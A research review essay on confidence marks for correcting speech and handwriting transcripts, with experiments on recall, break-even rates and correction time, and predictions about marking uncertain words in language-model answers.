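In the two-step mode, checking the doubtful snippets reduced the WER from 28.4% to 25.0%. Transcribing the video again reduced it to 18.7% with no further work from the lecturer. The total editing time was almost the same as in the first phase, although the initial transcripts had more errors. After allowing for the lecturers' practice, Valor Miró and colleagues found the two-step mode significantly more efficient than full post-editing (4.7 points against 3.2, p = 0.02).

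Most of the improvement came from corrections that lecturers had made earlier. To adapt the recogniser, the researchers used up to 25 minutes of reviewed speech per lecturer, most of it from the previous phases. With only the roughly four minutes from the snippets, the second transcription would have had a WER of 24.0%, and the gain in efficiency would no longer have been significant. It might have worked as well to adapt the recogniser to a lecturer's earlier transcripts and then ask for one full correction, but the researchers did not test this simpler procedure. Lecturers would probably have preferred it, because they objected to working on the same video twice. According to the 2014 article, the two-step mode saved only 5% of the time.

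Corrections can also help the recogniser with the words right beside them. Serrano, Giménez and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive Handwriting Recognition with Limited User Effort*, tested this on old Spanish manuscripts, using a recogniser built much like the older speech recognisers. One line reads "cuatro dias despues de la ratificacion, esto es el 20 de Octubre" ("four days after the ratification, that is, on 20 October"). The software's version had these errors:

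| Correct text | Recognised as | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | la | 0.36 |
| Octubre | este | 0.61 |
| ratificacion, | ratificacion (no comma) | 0.73 |
| esto | este | 0.90 |
| cuatro | cetro | 0.92 |

A corrector who checks only the three lowest-scoring words leaves the errors "cetro" and the first "este" in the line. The software fixed both when it searched again for the most likely reading that contained the three corrections. But searching again can also introduce errors. In another run, the software recognised the line again after each correction. Entering "20" made it change "ratificacion" to "estimacion", and the corrector never saw the new word because it scored 0.89.

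On a manuscript from 1545, recognising each line again lowered the WER by 5 points when people checked one word per line, and by 2.5 points when they checked four. On a multilingual manuscript from 1891, it helped only when people checked one or two words per line. Recognising a line again took about 30 seconds each time, so the researchers favoured waiting until the corrector had finished the line before doing it.

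### Choosing how many errors to accept

Guided correction needs a rule for when to stop. *Active Interaction and Learning in Handwritten Text Transcription* (Serrano, Giménez and colleagues, 2011) describes software that lets the user set a tolerable error rate. The software estimates the errors in the unchecked text and has the user check more words only while the estimate is above that rate. On the 1891 manuscript, tolerating a WER of 9%, or about one error per line, saved 29% of the actions that full checking required. Tolerating 18% saved 49%. An action here is an edit or a check of a word that turns out to be right.

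The savings were smaller than they could have been, because the software overestimated the remaining errors. Raw confidence scores would have caused the opposite problem. In *Effective Balancing Error and User Effort in Interactive Handwriting Recognition*, Serrano, Civera and colleagues (2014) found that over 40% of the recognised words in the 1545 manuscript had a score of 1, and that almost a quarter of the errors lay above the threshold that best separated right words from wrong ones. They therefore grouped words by score and counted how often the words in each group had been wrong in text that someone had already checked:

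expected errors left = *a* × sum, over all unchecked words, of the error rate for words with that score

The factor *a* is the average number of edits per wrong word, which can exceed 1 because one wrong word may replace two words on the page. With the new estimate and a limit of 9%, a corrector had to check 51.1% of the words and ended with a WER of about 9%. With the older estimate, the corrector had to check 67% of the words and ended with a WER of 7%.

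So even if every line contains an error, the corrector has to check half the words. The first checks are the most useful, because the lowest-scoring word in a line was wrong 80% of the time and the next lowest 60%.

All these manuscript results come from simulated correctors that never make mistakes. The simulations also count words or actions instead of seconds, so they leave out the time spent jumping around the text, which seems to have slowed the lecturers down.

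### Choosing passages by the time they take

Sperber, Simantzik and colleagues (2014), in *Segmentation for Efficient Supervised Language Annotation with an Explicit Cost-Utility Tradeoff*, included this cost. Their data showed that transcribers took longer per word on short segments, because each new segment requires them to pick up the context again. Long segments avoid this but contain more words that are already right. The software looks for the best compromise using two predictions for every possible segment of up to 20 words:

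- Errors removed: the sum of (1 − confidence score) over the words, multiplied by the share of errors that the transcriber usually corrects. The researchers first adjusted the scores, which were too high.
- Time needed: an estimate from the segment's length, the duration of its audio and its average confidence score. The software learns this separately for each transcriber from 200 practice segments.

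The software then divides the transcript into segments to type and segments to skip, in a way that minimises the total time needed to reach a chosen WER. It favours segments with many expected errors per second, but it compares ways of dividing the whole transcript, because adding a word to one segment changes which words are left for the next.

In one of the researchers' examples, typing a single wrong word takes 4 seconds, and typing two adjacent wrong words together takes 5. Correcting both words as one segment therefore removes 2 errors in 5 seconds, or 0.4 per second, while correcting them as two separate segments takes 8 seconds, or 0.25 errors per second.

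Now suppose that there are *k* correct words between the two errors. The two times in the illustration fit a simple rule of 3 seconds to get into a segment plus 1 second per word. By that rule,

one long segment = 3 + (*k* + 2) = 5 + *k* seconds

two short segments = 2 × (3 + 1) = 8 seconds

When only one or two correct words separate two errors, retyping them along with the errors is quicker than skipping them. With three correct words, both methods take the same time, and with more, skipping them is quicker. By this reasoning, the lecturers in Valencia usually had the worst arrangement, because they checked single words in order of confidence score rather than in the order of the talk.

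Three people tested the method on two TED talks whose transcripts had a WER of 19.96%. For comparison, they also corrected natural phrases averaging 8.6 words, starting with the phrase that had the lowest average confidence score. In both conditions they typed each segment from scratch and could see the recognised text around it.

| Transcriber | Natural phrases: time | Natural phrases: final WER | Chosen segments: time | Chosen segments: final WER |
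|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44:05 | 12.26% | 33:01 | 12.18% |
| Second | 36:19 | 12.75% | 29:54 | 12.77% |
| Third | 52:42 | 12.70% | 37:57 | 12.50% |
| Average | 44:22 | 12.57% | 33:37 | 12.48% |

All three participants were faster with the chosen segments and reached about the same accuracy. They removed 8.93 errors per minute instead of 6.68, an increase of 34%. Sperber and colleagues report the same figures as a 25.2% speed-up, meaning the reduction in time per error. Each person transcribed both talks twice, and practice must have helped the second time, but the researchers reversed the order of the methods between the talks. Participants thought the chosen segments were harder to work with because they often broke up phrases.

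Both conditions used confidence scores to decide what to correct, so the experiment shows the value of choosing segments well but not whether partial correction is better than reading everything. The software also predicted the error rate inaccurately, aiming for a WER of 15% when the result was about 12.5%. The result was better than predicted here, but an error of the same size in the other direction would matter to someone who had promised a certain accuracy.

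The same approach can start from a time limit instead of a target WER. Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2017), in *Transcribing Against Time*, choose the segments whose correction should remove the most errors within that limit.

### Where unread errors are acceptable

Partial correction makes most sense when there is far more text than anyone can read. In the roughly 37 hours it takes to correct 100 ten-minute lectures with guidance, lecturers could fully correct about 42. Given the Valencia results on efficiency, the total number of errors removed might be similar. For a searchable archive, 100 improved transcripts are probably more useful than 42 good ones and 58 untouched ones, because a search can succeed even if many other words are wrong. The main risk is that the recogniser gets a rare name wrong with high confidence, so nobody checks it and a search for it finds nothing.

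Partly checked transcripts can also be used as training data. Serrano and colleagues retrained their recogniser on the 1545 manuscript after simulated correctors had checked three of the roughly 11 words in each line. If the software recognised the lines again after the corrections, the retrained recogniser's WER was about 3 points higher than the 36.5% achieved by training on fully checked text. Without that step, the gap was 6.6 points. Their tests on the 1891 manuscript suggest that doubtful words nobody has checked should be left out of the training data. On a more varied collection of handwriting, however, adding partly checked text lowered the WER only from 42.6% to 42.0%.

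Correcting only the doubtful words is a poor choice for medical notes, court records or any other text that has to be right throughout. At 150 words a minute, a ten-minute lecture with a WER of 8% after correction still has about 120 errors. These are in words the recogniser scored highly, so nothing warns a later reader of them. Someone has to check the whole text of such records against the recording.

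## Tests with current speech recognisers

Most of the correctors in the earlier experiments worked with recognisers built before 2015. Current recognisers are end-to-end models that make fewer mistakes on the same material. Kuhn and colleagues tested the marks from nine current recognisers. The marks still missed about half of the wrong words, and people who saw the marks corrected transcripts about as well as people who didn't.

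### How well nine recognisers mark their errors

Kuhn and colleagues ran 90 English recordings, each three minutes long, through eight commercial services and Whisper, a freely available recogniser from OpenAI. They compared the resulting 810 transcripts with the correct text, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. For each transcript they then looked for the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

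F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the averages for each recogniser, from lowest to highest WER. The last column is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong word has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Recogniser | WER | Average score | Best threshold (standard deviation) | Precision | Recall | AUC |
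|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.99 | 0.87 (0.12) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.92 | 0.55 (0.16) | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Amazon | 8% | 0.98 | 0.92 (0.09) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.95 | 0.87 (0.09) | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.94 | 0.70 (0.22) | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.94 | 0.81 (0.10) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.98 | 0.93 (0.06) | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
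| IBM | 15% | 0.87 | 0.77 (0.05) | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.94 (0.05) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best threshold for each transcript, and finding that threshold requires the correct text. A designer has to choose a threshold in advance, and Whisper's best threshold varied so much between recordings that any fixed value would be far off for many of them.

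About half of the marks were on errors, which is quite good compared with the MEDLINE system, where fewer than one marked word in ten was wrong. Recall is the bigger problem. It averaged 52% across the nine recognisers, not counting words missing from the transcript. Missing words made up very roughly 18% of all errors, so counting them would lower average recall to about 43%.

Bondarenko and colleagues write that highlighting uncertain places allows quick correction "without the need to read the whole transcription". With recall this low, a corrector who checked only the highlighted places would miss about half of the wrong words and most of the omitted ones.

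The scores were more useful for comparing whole transcripts. For every recogniser, transcripts with a lower average score tended to have a higher WER, and for Deepgram and IBM the relationship was strong (rank correlations of −0.84 and −0.88). Someone with many transcripts to correct could use the averages to decide which to start with.

### Why a lower error rate did not bring better marks

Overconfidence is the usual explanation for poor marks, and several of these recognisers were clearly overconfident. SpeechText.AI's average score of 0.98 implies that 2% of the words are wrong, but its WER was 13%. Deepgram's developer documentation suggests estimating the number of errors in a transcript as (1 − average score) × number of words. This gives 28 errors for a transcript of 466 words, the average length in this dataset, but Deepgram's measured WER implies 56, of which perhaps ten were missing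 words.

However, scores that are uniformly too high do no harm if the designer raises the threshold to match, and Kuhn and colleagues used the best threshold for every transcript. The marks are limited by the many wrong words that score as high as right ones. Whisper's average score implied a 6% error rate, close to the actual 8%, but its marks still missed 46% of the wrong words.

Whisper's AUC of 0.83 means that 17% of the correct words score lower than a typical wrong word, which is more than 70 words in a 466-word transcript. A threshold low enough to avoid marking most of these words misses many errors.

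Fewer errors also make precision harder to achieve. In this invented example, the marks always cover half of the wrong words and 3% of the right ones, in a text of 1,000 words:

| Wrong words | Marked errors | False marks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 24 | 81% |
| 80 | 40 | 28 | 59% |
| 20 | 10 | 29 | 25% |

The scores separate right words from wrong ones equally well in all three rows. When the recogniser improves from 80 wrong words to 20, it would have to mark only 0.7% of the right words, down from 3%, just to keep the precision at 59%. This helps explain why Deepgram and IBM, with WERs of 12% and 15%, had more useful marks than AssemblyAI, with a WER of 6%.

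### Correcting while the recording plays

For the second part of their study, Kuhn and colleagues asked 36 native German speakers to correct three German transcripts produced by Whisper, with WERs of 5.5% to 6.3%. Each participant corrected one transcript without marks, one with balanced marks on about 4% of the words, and one with heavy marks on 13% to 21%. The order of the three interfaces varied between participants. The researchers told participants that the marks could miss errors and could fall on correct words.

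Participants edited the text as the recording played and could not replay any of it. The researchers chose this procedure because some people would otherwise have put in much more effort than others, which could have hidden the effect of the marks. Because the time was fixed, the experiment compares how much people corrected but cannot show whether marks would let them finish sooner.

*Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a study in which 75 people tried correcting captions live. The results suggest that non-professionals can improve captions enough for deaf and hard-of-hearing users to rate them as understandable.

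The next table shows the main results. Participants gave their ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| | No marks | Balanced marks | Heavy marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in WER | 47% | 48% | 45% |
| Odds of editing a marked error, relative to an unmarked one (95% interval) | – | 2.64 (1.87 to 3.73) | 1.31 (0.84 to 2.03) |
| Quality of the transcript (7 = very good) | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Number of marks (7 = far too many) | – | 4.2 | 5.3 |
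| Correctness of the marks (7 = very correct) | – | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Usefulness of the marks (7 = very helpful) | – | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The differences in WER were not significant (p = .77). Balanced marks showed a gain of 1 point, but judging by the published statistics, their true effect could be anywhere from a loss of roughly 7 points to a gain of roughly 9. The experiment therefore does not rule out a useful benefit or a similar loss.

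The task may have moved too fast for the marks to help much. A three-minute transcript of average length with a WER of 6% has about 28 errors, or one every six or seven seconds. The lecturers in Valencia needed 4.4 seconds to deal with a wrong word. At that speed, repairs alone would take about two of the three minutes, and a participant who is still typing one correction can't do much about the next mark. Time pressure could also have made the marks more useful, because people who can't check everything have more need of guidance. The experiment does not show which effect was stronger.

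### Whether the marks attracted corrections

With balanced marks, the odds that participants edited an error were 2.64 times as high when it was marked as when it was unmarked. For example, if they edited 35% of the unmarked errors, they would have edited 59% of the marked ones.

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that the marks drew attention to words as long as there were not too many marks. This is plausible, but errors with low confidence scores may be easier to notice even without a mark. Kuhn and colleagues could have checked this in their unmarked condition, as Vertanen and Kristensson did, but they report no such comparison.

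The interval around 2.64 is probably also too narrow. Everyone corrected the same three transcripts, so a few obvious errors that happened to have low scores could have raised the figure, and the test counts each person's response to those errors as independent evidence.

With heavy marks, the difference between marked and unmarked errors could have been due to chance. More than half of these marks must have been false, since they covered at least 13% of the words and only about 6% of the words were errors. Seven of the 16 participants who commented on the marks said they had started to ignore them.

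False marks may also have led participants to change correct words, but Kuhn and colleagues do not report such changes separately. Sarti and colleagues found that English-to-Italian translators edited more than twice as much with highlights as without them, regardless of how the researchers had chosen the highlights.

### What the correctors thought of the marks

Participants rated balanced marks significantly better than heavy ones for number, correctness and usefulness. They thought the number of balanced marks was about right, but rated their usefulness almost exactly neutral and their correctness below the middle of the scale. Kuhn and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe the ratings for balanced marks as positive.

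Ten of the 16 people who commented found the marks irritating. Three said they had been optimistic about the idea before trying it, much like the deaf and hard-of-hearing caption readers. The study also asked participants which interface they preferred, but the published counts add up to 40 for 36 people, so they are too unreliable to use.

### A match with the earlier break-even estimate

If Vertanen and Kristensson's gain of 11 points on marked errors and apparent loss of 11 on unmarked ones also applied to Whisper, with its average recall of 0.54, the change in the overall correction rate would be

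0.54 × 11 − 0.46 × 11 = about 1 point

Kuhn and colleagues observed a gain of 1 point with balanced marks. This match with the prediction is encouraging but only suggestive, partly because the margin of error is so wide that almost any prediction of a small effect would have fitted.

The recall of 0.54 also excludes missing words. Vertanen and Kristensson's interface showed possible omissions as gaps, so their estimates cover all errors. Kuhn and colleagues report a balanced mix of wrong, extra and missing words in the three German transcripts. If a third of the errors were missing words, the marks could have covered only about 36% of all errors, and the formula would predict a loss of about 3 points. The experiment cannot distinguish a loss of 3 points from a gain of 1.

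There is also no strong reason to expect the same 11 points in such a different task. Vertanen and Kristensson's participants checked their own English dictation at their own pace, with automatic repairs. Without marks, they found 81% of the errors. The German participants removed only about half, so marks could in principle have helped them much more. The recall of 0.54 comes from the English recordings, so it may not apply to the three German transcripts.

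### Slowing down doubtful sentences

Some people can't look at a transcript because they are blind, driving or using a device without a screen. Nowrin and Vertanen slowed the synthetic voice for doubtful sentences with these users in mind. Their participants, all sighted, recorded messages of five to ten words and heard the recogniser's version once before judging whether it was correct.

| Playback | Correct judgements | Time to listen and decide |
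|---|---|---|
| All sentences at normal speed (200 words per minute) | 80% | 4.52 s |
| All sentences slow (140 words per minute) | 76% | 5.43 s |
| Only doubtful sentences slow | 85% | 4.85 s |
| Beep before doubtful sentences | 79% | 5.42 s |

Slowing only the doubtful sentences produced 12% more correct judgements than slowing everything and took 11% less time. The researchers emphasise these figures in their abstract, but the comparison with normal speed matters more to a designer, since that is what people would otherwise hear. Slowing the doubtful sentences took 7% longer than playing everything at normal speed, and the 5-point gain in correct judgements was not significant.

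Participants could also have done fairly well by listening only to the speed. In a pilot test, the threshold caught 85% of the sentences that contained errors and left 75% of the correct sentences unmarked. Someone who answered "error" whenever the voice slowed down would therefore be right 75% to 85% of the time, even without understanding the words. The beep gave participants the same information, and they were right 79% of the time. Slowing may have helped more than the beep because it also made the words easier to understand, but the difference was not significant.

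Slowing is only partly comparable to visual marking because it applies to a whole sentence rather than a particular word. Listeners cannot jump from one doubtful place to the next or skim the unmarked words, but they may still listen less carefully to sentences at normal speed. Nowrin and Vertanen do not report how often participants missed errors in those sentences.

Hearing that a sentence is wrong is also easier than finding the error. Across all conditions, participants located 49% of the errors. They found 62% of the missing words and 49% of the wrong ones, but only 2% of the extra ones. To report an error, they clicked on a word in the original sentence or on a button between two words. That layout may have favoured missing words over extra ones, because the original sentence contained only the missing words. Nowrin and Vertanen suggest slowing or repeating individual doubtful words,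 which would be closer to underlining them.

### Better error detectors

Several research groups have built better ways to find errors than the scores that Kuhn and colleagues tested. Making scores more accurate as probabilities does not necessarily help find errors. Jia and Van hamme did this on English audiobooks. When they grouped words with similar scores, the largest gap between a group's average score and its actual share of right words fell from 17.9 percentage points to 8.2. A designer could choose a threshold more sensibly with the new scores, but the AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.899, which means they were slightly worse at separating right words from wrong ones.

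Training on the same kind of speech as the test recordings made more difference. The recogniser did badly on recordings from volunteers with varied equipment. When Jia and Van hamme trained their method on 20,000 utterances of this kind, its AUC on these recordings rose from 0.79 to 0.89. For dinner-party conversations, similar training left the AUC at 0.83.

Larger models may reduce the need for training data that resembles the recordings being transcribed. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, trained Whisper to estimate how likely each word in a transcript is to be correct, given the recording. On eight datasets unlike the training data, the smallest version of Whisper beat a conventional confidence estimator of about the same size, and the large version did better still.

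In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) trained a detector for speech recorded by distant microphones at meetings and dinner parties. It looks for errors that a cleaner recording would fix. The table compares its recall, when half of the flagged tokens are errors, with that of a method that only measures how widely the recogniser's probability is spread over the possible tokens.

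| Recordings | Share of wrong tokens | Recall from the spread of probabilities | Recall from the trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI meetings | 21.5% | 24% | 62% |
| NOTSOFAR-1 meetings | 16.4% | 29% | 69% |
| CHiME-6 dinner parties | 24.8% | 50% | 80% |
| DiPCo dinner parties | 19.3% | 29% | 37% |

Recall on DiPCo seems to have been low because the researchers had only 0.7 hours of its data for training. Recall rose to 58% with a detector trained on the larger CHiME-6 collection.

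The detector also estimates how many words are missing before each token, so it covers errors that ordinary scores miss. But its recall is not directly comparable with the figures from Kuhn and colleagues, because it excludes errors that the recogniser would make even with a clean recording, and because a precision of 50% is easier to reach when a fifth of the tokens are wrong.

Parashar and colleagues use the detector to ask speakers to repeat doubtful phrases. On the AMI meetings, this removed 16% of the word errors when recordings from close microphones were used in place of the speakers' replies. By the researchers' measure of the burden on speakers, that would take about five interruptions a minute, which few people in a meeting would tolerate. A corrector could check the same phrases afterwards without interrupting anyone. Neither Parashar and colleagues nor Aggarwal and colleagues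 tested their detectors with human correctors. If marks with a recall of 80% had the effects that Vertanen and Kristensson measured, they would raise the overall correction rate by about 7 percentage points.

*HTEC* (2023) describes software that predicts which words in a human transcript are wrong and suggests replacements. It helped professional annotators reduce their word error rate by 15.1% in relative terms. A trained detector can therefore be useful in practice, but the annotators also saw the suggested replacements, so the figure does not measure the value of marking alone.

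### An adjustable threshold in EchoVideo

Transcript-editing programs already offer confidence marking to ordinary users, and some let them choose the threshold. EchoVideo, Echo360's platform for lecture recordings, has a "Word Confidence" slider above the transcript and underlines every word that scores below the chosen percentage.

The slider starts at the transcript's average score. An adaptive setting makes sense because the best threshold varies between recordings, but the average is probably too high to balance catching errors against marking correct words. The average score was above the best threshold for eight of the nine recognisers that Kuhn and colleagues tested, and equal to it for Google's. With Whisper's scores, the slider would start at about 0.94 instead of 0.70, which would mark more errors but also many more correct words.

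Echo360 suggests first lowering the threshold slider to find terms that the recogniser repeatedly gets wrong, correcting them with search and replace, then raising the slider to review the remaining words one by one. This is a good use of the marks, since an editor can correct a name throughout a lecture in one step. The company also suggests lowering the threshold for speakers with strong accents, to reduce the number of underlined words. This keeps the screen readable but hides marks in recordings that probably have more errors.

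When a user changes any word in a line and moves to another line, the editor also removes all the underlining from the first line, on the assumption that the user has checked all of it. If "a" and "Sunday" are both underlined in "call back on a Sunday", a corrector who deletes the "a" and moves on loses the mark on "Sunday", which is still wrong. Saving the new version permanently removes the scores for that line, so a second corrector gets no warning either.

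Echo360 warns that the slider does not replace reading the entire transcript and checking it against the recording. Sonix, whose editor shows doubtful words in lighter colours, likewise calls its marks a supplement to proofreading. Users do not always get this advice. *Editing a Transcript and Adding Captions in EchoVideo*, a guide from the American university SVSU, gives the example of setting the slider to 97% and tells users to focus on correcting the underlined words.

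## What the results predict for reviewing language-model text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give each possible next token a probability as they write, much as current speech recognisers do. An interface can therefore underline the doubtful words in a chatbot's answer as easily as those in a transcript. If readers treat these marks the way correctors do, the transcript experiments predict which errors they will find.

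### Five predictions

1. Readers find more of the marked errors than they would in plain text. Visible underlining had this effect in the dictation experiment by Vertanen and Kristensson.
2. Readers may find fewer of the unmarked errors. The evidence for this in the same experiment was weaker, but the mammogram studies point the same way.
3. The total improves only if the marks cover enough of the errors. With a gain and a loss of 11 points each, as in the dictation experiment, they have to cover more than half.
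4. Readers ignore heavy marking. In the study by Kuhn and colleagues, heavy marks had no clear effect on which errors people edited.
5. Marks save little time if readers still have to go through the whole text. Underlining did not make people faster at checking their dictation, and the lecturers in Valencia saved time only by leaving most of the transcript unchecked.

Researchers could test these predictions by giving some people plain text and others the same text with light or heavy marks. They would have to time everyone and separately count the errors found inside and outside the marks.

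The following example is illustrative, because it borrows the gain and loss of 11 points from dictated newspaper text. Suppose that a language model's report contains 100 errors and the marks cover 30 of them. The change in the correction rate is

0.30 × 11 − 0.70 × 11 = 3.3 − 7.7 = −4.4 points

At the rates from the dictation experiment, readers of the plain report would find about 82 errors. With marks, they would find about three more of the marked errors and about eight fewer of the unmarked ones, or about 77 in total. The loss is less certain than the gain, and the result depends heavily on it. With no loss, the correction rate would rise by 3.3 points, but a loss of just under 5 points on the unmarked errors would cancel that gain.

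### Where the reader has to look for the truth

A person correcting a transcript can usually check a word against the recording or page image in a second or two, but someone reading a chatbot's answer about a drug often has to find a source first. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) includes a survey of people who use AI in medical work. In it, 85% said they cross-referenced external sources to deal with hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

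A correct mark could help a reader of language-model text less than it helps a transcript corrector, because the reader may suspect the claim, fail to find a good source, and let it stand. A false mark also does more harm, because a reader who can't settle the matter may delete a true statement, while a corrector who replays the word knows within seconds that it was right.

The comparison with transcripts works better for translations, summaries and clinical notes, because the reader has the original text or conversation. The professional translators studied by Sarti and colleagues could check every highlighted phrase against its source, but the highlights still did not make them consistently faster. A summary is harder to check than a translation because one sentence may depend on several pages, whereas a word in a transcript depends on half a second of sound.

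### What a low probability means

A speaker says one particular word at each point in a recording, so at most one of the recogniser's candidates for that point is right. A language model, however, often has several good ways to continue. In an invented example about a planning application, it might give "rejected" a probability of 0.40, "refused" 0.35 and "declined" 0.25. All three would be accurate, but an interface that marks tokens below 0.5 would mark whichever one the model chose. If the model then gave the wrong year for the decision with a probability of 0.95, the interface would not mark it.

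*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a model may give even a wrong guess a high probability because the guess fits patterns in the training text. In code completion, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) found that highlighting the code programmers were likely to edit helped more than highlighting low-probability code.

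Researchers have tried to separate doubt about wording from doubt about facts. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) gives each token two scores. Roughly, *aleatoric* uncertainty is high when many continuations are possible, and *epistemic* uncertainty is high when the model lacks knowledge. A word takes the highest value of each among its tokens, and then

unreliability = aleatoric uncertainty × epistemic uncertainty

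Multiplying a word's two scores gives 0.09 for invented scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.56 for 0.7 and 0.8. This removes marks from words like "rejected", where the model was uncertain about the wording but confident of the correct fact. It does not help with the wrong year if the model was confident of it, because one low score makes the product low.

Software can also ask the model the same question several times. If the model names one protein as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib in one answer and a different protein in the next, it is probably guessing. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry in a competition to find false passages in language-model text, used variation between answers this way. In an example from its error analysis, the software marked the false passage but also marked others. This method would miss an error that the model repeats in every answer.

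### Facts that the text leaves out

Vertanen and Kristensson could show a possible missing word as a gap, because every spoken word has a place in the transcript. A summary should leave out most of its source, so a reader looking for omissions has to know the source and judge which of the missing facts were important.

Omissions may make up a large share of the errors in clinical notes. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes from three AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's note from the conversation with the patient. Two AI models tried to refute each suspected error, and 618 survived. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits. Differences in method alone could produce a gap this large, according to the study. In its own tests, changing only the instructions to the AI reviewers raised the share of suspected errors they confirmed from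 9.3% to 79.0%.

If marks can fall only on words in the note, they can't flag omissions. Their recall therefore can't exceed 77% when 23% of the errors are omissions, or 46% when 54% are. The lower limit is below the break-even point from the dictation experiment. If 23% of the errors are omissions and marks cover half of the rest, recall would be about 38%, and the correction rate would fall by about 2.5 points. These calculations assume that marks distract people from omissions as much as from other unmarked errors. Marks could distract people more from omissions, since they draw the reader's eyes to the note and omissions are easier to notice in the source.

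Automatic checkers have a similar difficulty, which *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls "omission blindness". One prompt it reproduces tells an AI reviewer to consider each item in the note that is worded differently from the conversation and ask whether it would mislead a clinician. This comparison would miss an allergy that the patient mentioned but the note left out.

### Marked numbers in search answers

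*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested whether marks help people catch errors in a language model's answers. The 120 online participants each played the owner of a delivery business choosing between two SUVs. The better one had more cargo space for its length. Participants asked for the measurements using a search tool that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The researchers chose GPT-3 because its successor, GPT-3.5, did not give them token probabilities.

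One group saw plain answers, a second saw measurements with a probability of 50% or less highlighted in red, and a third also saw the other measurements highlighted in green. Schemes with more than two colours had worked less well in pilot tests. Highlighting only measurements avoids most of the problem with wording, because a model has few alternative ways to write "47". The tool usually gave correct measurements in the first two comparisons. In the third, the first answer often contained a wrong measurement with a low probability, typically a car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

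The table also uses figures from a preprint of the same study by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*.

| | No marks | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice in the third comparison | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Questions asked, first two comparisons (average) | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Questions asked, third comparison | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
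| Reliability of the answers (5 = best) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The marks raised the share of correct choices by 27 and 32 percentage points. Both increases were significant and much larger than the 11 points in the dictation experiment. One reason is that people rarely checked answers without marks. In the third comparison, 19 participants in the group without marks put the whole comparison into their first question. All 19 received a wrong answer, but only two asked a meaningful follow-up. Among participants with marks who began the same way, 5 of 24 followed up in the second comparison and 15 of 31 in the third.

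The result is less impressive than it looks for two reasons. First, participants chose between two cars, so guessing without the tool would have been right half the time. The wrong measurements led the group without marks to do far worse than that, and marks only brought the others back to roughly the level of guessing. Second, checking was unusually easy. The follow-up questions show that many people did check, but the researchers had supplied GPT-3 with the true measurements for every question except the first one in the third comparison. Someone who asks a real chatbot the same thing twice may well get the same wrong number again.

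Marks did not save time. Both groups with marks took longer over the third comparison than the group without them, and participants who saw red and green were also slightly slower in the first two comparisons, where there was little to catch. The transcript results also showed no time savings, but here the extra time mostly went into checks that people would otherwise have skipped. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people using an ordinary search engine needed 3.4 minutes for a comparison of this kind. Each comparison involves four measurements, so each measurement took about 50 seconds, far longer than a glance at a marked word in a transcript.

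The researchers arranged for the wrong measurements to have low probabilities, so the experiment did not measure errors outside the marks. A fourth comparison, with a wrong measurement in green or unmarked, would have tested whether people trusted that measurement more than they would in plain text.

Any such loss would probably have been limited, since people who already miss most errors can't miss many more. If participants had made the correct choice 26% of the time when a plain answer contained an error of this kind, the loss could not exceed 26 points. Treating correct choices as errors caught, and using the gain of 32 points, the break-even recall would be at most

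26 / (32 + 26) = 45%

With a loss of 5 points, marks would need a recall of only 14% to break even. Marks with a recall of 30%, which lowered the correction rate by 4.4 points in the earlier example, would then raise it by about 6 points. Marks may therefore help people who casually read a chatbot's answers more than people who already check every line. This estimate is generous because the gain comes from an experiment in which checking was very easy.

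### Marks on harder questions

The gains seem to shrink when people can't easily settle their doubts. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had written in advance. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could search the web or open links before they decided. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four displays:

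- The answer alone.
- The answer with a single uncertainty score, which the model itself had stated.
- A diagram of the reasoning, with a score from the model for each step.
- The answer with red shading behind the words, darker where the token probabilities were lower. Participants could set a threshold to reduce the shading.

People agreed with the model more often when words were shaded. The other two kinds of score did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. No display reliably improved accuracy, which the researchers suggest may be because the questions were so hard. If the extra agreement was spread evenly over the model's right and wrong answers, it would have done as much harm as good.

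The shading made people more trusting, which is the opposite of what its designers would want. One explanation is that when an answer has a few dark words and many pale ones, readers may assume the pale ones have been checked. That would fit the prediction about unmarked errors. But people agreed or disagreed with whole answers, and the main results do not separate errors in shaded words from errors elsewhere. They also do not include an effect on speed. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept answers in which the model was confident and wrong, so some errors probably had little or no shading.

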